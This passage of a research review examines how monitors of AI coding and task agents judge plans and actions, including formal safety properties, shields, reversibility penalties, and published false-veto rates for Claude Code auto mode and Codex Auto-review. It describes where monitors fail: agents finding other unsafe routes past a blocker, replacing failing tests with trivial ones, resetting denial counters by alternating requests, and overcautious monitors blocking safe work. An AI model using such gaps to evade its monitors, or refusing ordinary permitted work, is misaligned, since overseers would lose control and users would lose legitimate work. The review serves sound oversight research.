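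*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a language model to review a plan. The language model either judges the plan directly or translates it into a formal model for a separate program to check. The verdicts and rejections in the table exclude cases in which the translation was unusable.

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Valid plans rejected | Unusable translations |
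|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, directly | 80.4% | 32.0% | none |
| GPT-4o, by translation | 52.1% | 54.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, directly | 99.6% | 0.4% | none |
| GPT-5, by translation | 95.9% | 6.7% | 6.9% |

Rejecting a valid plan is the equivalent of a false veto on a single action. When judging plans directly, GPT-4o made this mistake about a third of the time, and GPT-5 almost never did. Both models did worse with the formal check because they made errors when translating plans for it. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, so a formal proof can apply to a different plan from the one under review.

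These results come from tasks where the reviewer knows all the rules. Nobody can list everything a change to a date library might affect, so a reviewer of software plans would probably do worse.

Researchers also use VAL's verdicts in training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using the verdict as a reward, and *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes keeping approved plans as training examples. Neither method penalizes a backward step in a valid plan. But if the domain description has a loophole, VAL also approves plans that exploit it. MONA's developers warned of a similar problem with simulated outcomes.

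### How people respond to plans

Claude Code users review both plans and individual actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents but 3 percent of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to than a single action does. If users had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, they would reject about 39 percent of sixteen-action plans even if they read each action no more carefully. They may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of a better one or left something out of their request. Anthropic didn't report how many rejected plans would have worked or how many approved ones failed, and its experiment with planted dangerous commands covered only single prompts. The two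 percentages therefore can't show whether people judge plans better than actions, or how they treat plans with backward steps.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people's judgments with the quality of the plans. The study gave 248 participants six everyday tasks and an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, oversee each action, do both or do neither. The table shows the group that could do neither, whose members only said whether they trusted the plan.

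| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing. In the currency task, one step of the plan contained both exchanges, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this, which raised the success rate to between 10 and 13 percent. But editing also made the three sound plans slightly worse on average.

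The alarm task includes a small reversal. The user asks for an alarm every weekday morning and then wants Thursday's canceled. Almost everyone trusted this plan, but the request included the cancellation, so nobody had to work out why the assistant would undo something it had just done.

A sound plan didn't guarantee a sound result either. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 ended wrongly, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. On the trip to Japan, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6 to 23 percent when participants could oversee each action, although nobody could change the plan once execution had begun. These failure rates are out of date because current agents carry out plans far more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but people may still trust tidy, flawed plans as the participants did.

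### When to check during execution

If execution can go wrong, somebody has to check it at some point. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing as a problem of minimizing the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything is right up to step i, and the agent will next ask for confirmation after step j. Let p_m be the probability that the agent carries out step m correctly. The probability that step m contains the first error is

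p_{i+1} × … × p_{m−1} × (1 − p_m)

In that case the user inspects steps i + 1 to m one by one to find the error, and the agent redoes the work from step m to step j. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but less frequent checks mean longer searches and more repeated work. The model weights each of these times by its probability and works backward from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints that minimizes the expected total time. After an error, it can calculate a new schedule for the remaining steps.

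Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 participants on online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. They simulated the agent and chose its errors in advance. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54 percent, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Task time fell by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but the extra checks increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

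The schedule was compared with checking only at the end, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with approving every action. The agent was also quite unreliable, and a more reliable one would need fewer checks. It had an 87.5 to 93 percent chance of getting each step right, so only about a third of runs would have been free of errors.

The model counts a step as correct if the agent carried it out properly, so it doesn't treat a planned reversal as an error. But it might schedule a check right after the first library edit, when the user would find sixty failing tests. The model lets checking time vary by step, so a designer could prevent this by entering a longer time for a half-finished migration, which takes longer to confirm than a finished one. That would push the check toward a point where all the tests should pass.

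In an earlier study with eight participants, Zhou and colleagues saw people make the opposite mistake. In three runs of Overcooked, participants noticed that something had gone wrong but failed to find the first error, because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Someone who knows that plans may go backward can tolerate an accidental step backward for too long.

### Approving a block of steps

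A plan with forty-one edits may be too long to review carefully in one pass. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study found long logs disorienting, even though their tasks had at most 16 steps. The plan can also go out of date. If it becomes clear only in the twelfth file that the new library handles time zones differently, the approved edits are no longer right.

A persuasive explanation can also win approval for a bad plan. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI system should need a person's approval for any consequential action, and that the person should have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. The system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. For the library, the system could ask which edits will repair the sixty tests. Schulman expected strong pressure to drop this requirement because it would slow everything down.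 The requirement would also work poorly if the agent wrote both the lesson and the quiz, since the agent could leave out whatever counted against its plan.

A compromise is to approve a limited block of steps, check that the agent keeps to it, and review again if it doesn't. The approval for the library replacement could specify:

- **Actions:** one change to the list of required libraries and one edit to each of forty named files.
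- **Conditions throughout:** the agent changes no test and no other file.
- **End condition:** the project uses the new library, and all 200 tests pass.
- **Limit:** the end condition must hold after forty-one edits.

A program can check all four conditions. The number of passing tests may fall during the block, and the last condition sets a deadline, which a simple limit on losses does not. The reviewer treats the block as one unit, much like one of Korf's macro-operators, and can follow the advice of MONA's developers to make steps as large as possible without risking irreversible harm.

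When the agent discovers the time-zone problem, it would have to stop and submit a revised plan. The new plan might begin by reverting eleven finished files, and the reviewer would see why. But the project would already be half converted, with many tests failing, so rejecting the new plan could leave it in that state. The agent should therefore save a copy of the project before the block starts, so the reviewer can restore it.

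Deciding how strictly to compare the agent's actions with the plan takes judgment. If the monitor requires an exact match, editing a forty-first file that the agent overlooked in its plan will trigger another review, even if the edit is harmless. If it checks only the end condition, the agent could meet it by replacing the failing tests with trivial ones.

The comparison also requires plan steps that correspond clearly to actions. He and colleagues note that users often couldn't tell which action a step would become, and suggest showing the predicted action beside each step. The monitor also needs to check what the agent actually did, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In one of Zhou and colleagues' travel tasks, the log recorded a click on July 4 while the screen showed July 9.

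### Harm that no single step reveals

Reviewing steps together can also expose a danger that a monitor judging each step separately might miss. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder to prepare a report, and later makes the folder public so that a colleague can read the report. Either action could be harmless on its own, but together they publish the list.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated runs in which a risk develops over several turns. Each run has labels for the first turn with a sign of danger and the turn at which harm would become irreversible. In one run, the first sign is a warning that some files are critical assets, and the later turn is the agent's command to delete them all without confirmation. A good monitor stops the agent between these two turns and correctly identifies the type of risk.

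Sixteen language models read each run turn by turn and decided whether to interrupt. The best, GPT-4o, made a well-timed stop with the right diagnosis in 40.74 percent of runs. It stopped too early in 31 percent and too late in less than 1 percent. On average, the sixteen models stopped too early in 47 percent of runs. Every run was heading for harm, so these early stops were not strictly false vetoes. But the models stopped before any sign of harm, so they would probably also stop safe runs that began the same way.

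Alarming words caused some of these premature stops. When the researchers replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's premature stops moved into the correct window. Backward steps are often described with words like "remove" and "delete", so a monitor with this weakness might block them regardless of the plan.

The benchmark shows that seeing the earlier turns isn't enough for good timing. All sixteen models could see them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse a monitor does when it judges actions in isolation.

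Reviewing the plan in advance wouldn't necessarily have protected the critical files either, because the warning appeared only after the agent had started. If the approved plan included the deletion, the agent would be following the plan exactly when it deleted the files. A monitor that checks a block of steps therefore has to call for a new review when the agent learns something the reviewer didn't know, even if its next action was already approved.

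## Judging harm and recoverability instead of progress

Deleting critical files does damage no matter how much it advances an agent's task. The first library edit breaks sixty tests but does no damage. A monitor could judge both actions correctly if it ignored progress and checked only whether an action causes harm or prevents recovery. Computer scientists have a fairly exact account of what such a monitor can guarantee.

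### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as two processes using a resource meant for one at a time. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program finishing.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. With a liveness property, every unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. They proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property.

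"No step may lower the score" is a safety property. Once the number of satisfied subgoals in the rebuilding problem drops from 1 to 0, the agent has violated it, even if the number later rises. "The task gets done" is a liveness property in the blocks world, where the agent can always reach the goal from its current state. In tasks with dead ends, such as swapping two registers, it also includes the safety property that the agent must never make the goal unreachable.

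Requiring a gain at every step is stricter than requiring completion. If the score has a limited number of values and only a finished task gets the highest, an agent that keeps acting and gains at every step must finish. But an agent can also finish without gaining at every step, as in the rebuilding plan. A monitor that only forbids losses also rejects that plan, and it doesn't ensure completion, because the agent could move C on and off A forever.

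### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concluded that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program's steps and can do nothing but stop the program. Most firewalls and operating-system checks work this way.

The argument depends on the fact that the monitor cannot predict what the program will do next. Suppose a run would be acceptable if completed but unacceptable if it ended halfway. The program might stop halfway, so the monitor has to forbid the first half, which also rules out the complete run.

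In the library case, suppose the policy is that all 200 tests must pass whenever the agent stops. After the first edit, 60 tests fail and the agent might stop there, so a monitor that can only halt the agent has to block the edit. Better judgment about progress wouldn't help as long as the monitor must enforce this policy and can only halt the agent.

Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but it then blocks some runs that the original policy allows. In the extreme case, a monitor that never lets the program start enforces every safety policy.

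A deadline turns part of the good outcome into a safety property. The monitor could allow at most forty-one edits in a row that leave tests failing, and stop the agent before the forty-second. The agent would then have followed the rule, but the project would still be broken.

### Holding actions back and taking them back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) also let the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program and insert actions of its own. They call a monitor with both powers an *edit automaton*. It should be *sound*, meaning that only acceptable sequences of actions reach the outside world, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the effect of any sequence that was already acceptable.

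Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor with these powers can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. The monitor holds back each action but lets the program run as if the action had taken place. When the held actions form an acceptable sequence, the monitor releases them all. Databases do much the same with a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all.

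The scratch copy in the library case can work this way. The monitor would release the edits once the new library was installed and all 200 tests passed. If the agent stopped after ten edits, the real project would be unchanged. The monitor could enforce the policy without blocking the plan.

But a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's reply, and then decide whether to send it. Ligatti and colleagues make this point themselves and add that some actions have a different effect if the monitor releases them late.

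GoEX, a system described by UC Berkeley researchers in 2024, runs an action first and lets a person undo it after seeing the result. When undoing is unreliable, GoEX limits the damage the action can do. Undoing works better for a file edit than for an email, because the recipient can still remember a deleted email.

### Keeping a way back open

Some monitors let actions through immediately but check that the agent can still stay out of trouble afterwards. One is the *shield* of Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A program builds it before the agent starts:

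1. The designer writes down what must never happen, along with a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action.
2. The program combines the two into a game, in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any response that the model allows.
3. It computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.
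4. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every possible response leaves the agent in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 liter a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could fill it. Nothing is wrong yet at that level, but a monitor that intervened only when the tank was nearly full would act too late.

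They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation. A shield for the blocks world would allow the agent to lift A, since its rules don't involve subgoals. In the register swap, a designer could forbid any state in which neither register nor any spare holds the first value. The shield would then block the agent from overwriting the first value before saving it, the move that a count of subgoals favors.

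A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action with a safe one. When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer can punish the agent for the action it proposed or give it the reward earned by the substitute. A punished agent learns to avoid the forbidden action, though with no guarantee that it always will, while an agent given the substitute's reward has no reason to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training in both cases.

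Computing the winning region in advance is impractical for many physical systems. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a *predictive safety filter*, which searches for a way to safety at each step instead:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a backup plan of fixed length that starts with this action, breaks no constraint, and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe.
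3. If it finds one, the action goes ahead and the filter stores the plan. If every workable plan starts differently, the filter substitutes the first action that is closest to the proposal.
4. If it finds no plan at all, it heads for the safe set along the rest of the last plan it stored.
5. If it reaches the end of that plan without finding a new one, the known controller takes over.

Judging recoverability takes much less foresight than applying the lookahead rules, which have to predict how the agent will continue. The filter only needs one continuation that it could carry out itself. In the library case, it could restore the last saved version of the project. A filter that checked for this option before every edit would approve all forty-one edits without having to predict any repairs.

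However, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. The 2018 filter leaves a margin for uncertainty, but Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a recovery mode, which temporarily relaxes the constraints and steers the system back to where the filter works. A software agent could fail in a similar way if it relied on a backup that nobody had ever tried to restore.

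Neither method makes the agent complete a task. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) treats stability, roughly the requirement that a system settles near its target, as something a designer has to add to the constraints. The paper demonstrates the combination on a driver-assistance system that has to follow a planned path.

Research suggests that the gap also matters for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behavior. In one of them, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions in simulated customer transactions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the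 field's main claims as very low.

Somebody also has to write the rules and the model, and a shield built from a wrong translation of the task would enforce the wrong rule. When language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark in the same review, they preserved the meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time.

### Counting lost options

A designer who can't list every bad outcome might measure how many options an action destroys. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops such a measure to discourage *side effects*, meaning disruptions that the task doesn't require.

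They contrast two examples. In one, an agent crossing a room could break a vase that stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the eggs are necessary. A constraint that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the task's reward:

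r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a *baseline* state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

The choice of baseline b affects how the agent behaves. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test environment, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If b is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

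For d, they propose *relative reachability*. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ_r^n, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a number up to 1. (If outcomes are partly random, an expected value replaces it.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

This makes breaking a hundred vases worse than breaking one, whereas a test of whether the baseline is still reachable treats them alike.

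The measure gives an encouraging result in the rebuilding problem. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and the agent can get from any of them to any other, so with γ_r = 1 no move costs anything. With γ_r = 0.9, slower access counts as a partial loss, and the three legal first moves get these penalties:

| First move | Subgoals that hold afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A to the table | 0 | 0.015 |
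| A onto C | 0 | 0.015 |
| C onto A | 1 | 0.075 |

Moving C onto A keeps the finished subgoal but puts every other arrangement one move further away. Putting A on the table undoes the subgoal but puts only two arrangements further away. The measure therefore ranks the necessary reversal above the move that a zero-tolerance progress monitor would approve.

*Attainable utility* considers how well the agent could pursue other goals it might have had, rather than which states it could reach. The penalty is the average change in that ability. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues compare with their own measure, gains count as well as losses, so an action that makes the agent more capable is also penalized. In their small grid worlds, both measures avoided the bad incentives the researchers tested for when combined with the skipped-action baseline.

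Neither calculation is feasible for a real software project, which has too many states to list. A designer would have to choose a small set of states or goals that matter, and the penalty would not cover losses outside that set.

### Learning what is reversible

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from experience by training a model to put pairs of events from recorded runs in chronological order. If one event always comes before the other, there is probably an irreversible action between them. If either can come first, the agent can presumably go back and forth.

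*Learning to Undo* (2025), which combines this idea with rolling back actions, defines the score for a pair of states as the share of recorded occurrences in which the state before the action comes earlier than the state after it. A score near 1 suggests the action is irreversible, and a score near 0.5 suggests it isn't. Grinsztajn and colleagues used their estimates both to penalize irreversible actions during learning and to reject them outright.

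Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method improved performance on several tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. A box in the wrong corner stays there, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. But rejecting every irreversible push would be too strict, because a marked square may be in a corner.

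An agent can also use such an estimate to decide when it needs a person's help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent trains a classifier to recognize states it can't get out of, then uses the classifier to check its current state.

The score describes what agents usually do, which isn't always what they could do. In recorded software projects, the old library would nearly always come before the new one, because few programmers switch back to a library they've abandoned. The first library edit would therefore score close to 1, and a monitor that rejected irreversible actions would veto it, even though a single command can undo it. Runs with more random exploration would correct the score, but people don't want an agent exploring at random in a live project.

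### Predicting a point of no return

Several actions that each look harmless can also add up to a loss of recoverability. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict this from an agent's record so far. They track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that reaches "violated" stays there, because it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

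Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one risk level to another, separately for four types of task. From these frequencies they calculated the probability of a violation within the next five steps. They call a state a *point of no return* if that probability exceeds 85 percent.

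Where such points lie depends heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, the probability was 85.1 percent from the mild level and 96.9 percent from the elevated one. In data handling, it was 56 to 67 percent. In system administration and debugging, it stayed below 5 percent from every level, so a monitor built on these figures would rarely interrupt the library replacement.

They tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. The last row of the table is a simple comparison calculated from their totals for all 357 runs.

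| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flag every communication and data-handling task | 96.8% | 11.7% |

SafetyDrift did far better than the language model and gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning. But a rule based only on task type would separate violating runs from safe ones about as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can detect danger within a task type. The monitor's advantage over the simple rule is that it lets the agent work until the risk level rises.

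The labels are also uncertain. The classifier can detect that the agent sent an email after reading customer data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the labeled violations may have been careful summaries. If so, some of the monitor's alarms that were counted as correct were false.

### The firewall and the database

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new server, but the firewall blocks the transfer. The agent proposes to turn off the firewall, copy the data, and turn the firewall back on.

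A monitor that checks only whether an action can be reversed would approve disabling the firewall, because one command restores it. But an intruder could get in during the transfer, and restoring the firewall wouldn't retrieve stolen records. SafetyDrift's rules don't cover exposing a system to outsiders, so disabling the firewall would count as an ordinary reversible action under them.

A shield whose model included intruders would instead block the plan, however short the transfer was. An attack could come at any moment, so no state with the firewall off would be in the winning region. Probabilistic shields, the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), could in principle allow a brief exposure if the chance of an attack was small enough, but someone would have to estimate that chance.

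Relative reachability handles the delay quite well. To catch later effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing afterwards either. A vase on a moving belt is still whole, but it breaks if nobody intervenes. A server without a firewall is still intact, but somebody may eventually break in. Because the comparison assumes that the agent stops after the action, it exaggerates the risk of a plan in which the agent soon turns the firewall back on.

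Stopping the agent is the worst response once the firewall is off, because it leaves the server exposed. Schneider gives the similar example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this by halting a program, because time keeps passing. It could enforce a limit in steps, but that wouldn't help here, since an agent waiting for a slow transfer takes no steps. The monitor needs to be able to insert an action. For example, it could approve the plan on condition that it controls a timer and restores the firewall itself after two minutes. Better still, it could ask the agent to open the firewall only to the new server's address.

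The last step of the migration is to delete the old database, because the company doesn't want to keep customer records in two places. The deletion can't be reversed, so a monitor that requires every step to be reversible would block it. SafetyDrift's rules define the combination of reading sensitive data, using the network and taking an irreversible action as a violation. The agent has already done the first two to copy the data, so a deletion marked as irreversible would count as a violation even though no data has leaked.

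Deleting the old database is acceptable only if there is a verified copy, and a monitor that can only halt the agent can enforce that condition. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. For the database, it would record whether the copy has passed its check and block the deletion until it has. Any later change to the old database would invalidate the check, because the copy might no longer match.

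Schneider warns that such a rule works only if it covers every way of performing the action. The agent could also destroy the database by erasing the disk or closing the hosting account. The monitor should also run the check itself, for instance by restoring the copy and comparing the records.

Even then, the rule only prevents a premature deletion. An agent that made a perfect copy and then stopped would follow the rule, but the company would still have its customers' records in two places.

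## How often action-by-action review blocks safe work

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review check actions for harm, authorization and reversibility, not for progress toward a goal. But their developers have published error rates from everyday use, which give some idea of how often reviewing single actions blocks harmless work.

### What the two reviewers read and block

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, a month before OpenAI released Auto-review.

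| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Commands, web requests, file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible comments and the results of its actions |
| When the agent has to stop | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

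Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. Auto-review's list is similar. Both reviewers also consider what the user asked for. Auto-review can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it, while auto mode's classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

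Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't affect the classifier's decision, and the results of actions because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at recognizing actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the agent's actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

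The classifier may not receive the reason for a backward step. If the agent ran a command to revert the eleven converted files after finding the time-zone problem, the classifier would get the command but not the discovery. Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's version-control status before commands that could discard uncommitted work. The status shows what would be lost, but the classifier still doesn't receive the agent's reason for discarding it.

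### Errors per action

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on actions from its employees' sessions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
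| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

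Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 actions behind the 0.4 percent figure include file reads and other actions that normally skip the classifier. If they do, the error rate among actions that normally reach it could be higher. The company has since strengthened the classifier without publishing a new false-positive rate.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

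The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were mistakes. The nearest figure comes from a separate test, in which Auto-review denied 0.9 percent of requests that users had approved. At that rate, if users would have approved nearly all of the 720 requests, about six of the seven denials blocked requests they would have approved.

Users often approve commands they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

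Some of Auto-review's denials may therefore have been right even though a user had approved the request. The study doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe work. Every planted command was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

### From single actions to long tasks

A small error rate adds up over a long task. If a reviewer wrongly blocks each safe action with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false veto in n reviewed actions is

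1 − (1 − f)^n

| False vetoes per reviewed action | 100 reviewed actions | 500 reviewed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode) | 33% | 87% |
| 0.9% (Auto-review, on requests users had approved) | 60% | 99% |

These figures are the chances of an interruption, and most interruptions don't end the task. They also cover only reviewed actions. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, 500 actions would include about 36 reviews, and the chance of a false veto would be about 28 percent. Reviewing fewer actions can therefore help as much as making the reviewer more accurate. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews of mundane actions to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

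Data from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, give a rough check on the arithmetic. About 10 percent of its sessions included a denial. If sessions had about 26 reviewed actions each, a false veto rate of 0.4 percent per action would be enough to produce that share. Anthropic presents the 10 percent figure as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

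Anthropic says a false positive usually requires only one retry, in which the agent reconsiders and finds another way. If errors were independent, even repeating the same action would almost always work. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three false positives in a row would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million.

By contrast, a veto caused by a backward step persists even if the agent retries the action or describes it differently. A monitor that blocks any drop in passing tests will block the first library edit every time, because the edit still breaks sixty tests. The agent can get around this by taking the 83-edit detour through a copy of the old code, but in the rebuilding problem it has no alternative to lifting block A.

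A low average error rate can hide such failures. Suppose a typical task has 100 reviewed actions and 5 percent of tasks require a backward step. Suppose also that the monitor blocks that step and the agent tries it three times before giving up. Over 100 tasks, the monitor would wrongly block 15 of roughly 10,000 actions, or 0.15 percent. That is less than half of auto mode's rate, but all five tasks that needed a backward step would fail.

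### What happens after repeated blocks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tracked what agents did after a reviewer rejected one of their actions. The agents handled simulated airline and retail requests in this study, which is the customer-transaction study from Dantas and colleagues' review. A second copy of the agent's small language model reviewed each action and returned any it rejected with the reason, for up to three attempts.

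A single rejection seems to have lowered the success rate only slightly. Agents succeeded in 18.7 percent of runs with a rejection but no technical error, and in 21.3 percent of runs with neither. But in 28 of the 1,980 reviewed runs, the reviewer rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason. Only one of those runs succeeded, although the system let the third proposal through by default. Sah and colleagues conclude that allowing five or ten attempts would have made almost no difference.

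The two models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, so current agents would probably recover more often. Their reviewers also checked procedure, such as whether the agent had verified a customer's identity, and an agent can usually fix a procedural mistake. A more capable agent would still fail if every possible plan included the blocked step.

Permissions fixed for a whole task can cause the same kind of failure. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs. One withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, and another did so in 11 percent. These rates are per task, and retrying can't restore a missing permission.

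Letting a person decide can save the task. When a session reaches auto mode's limit on blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If a progress monitor had the same fallback, the person who had asked for the new library would soon get to review the first library edit, and the false veto would interrupt the task instead of ending it. In an unattended session, though, Claude Code ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

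Codex ends the agent's current turn instead. The user can then approve the exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through Auto-review again, which can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Any approval between denials resets the consecutive count, so an agent that alternates between a blocked request and acceptable ones can receive ten denials before it has to stop.

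If review falls back to people, users who approve nearly every prompt would probably approve a sound backward step, but also many actions that cause accidental losses.

### When half the alarms are false

An audit from October 2026 gives much worse numbers than 0.4 percent. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four small, openly available safety monitors and found that 239 were on safe runs. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4 to 57.9 percent, depending on the monitor and the test collection.

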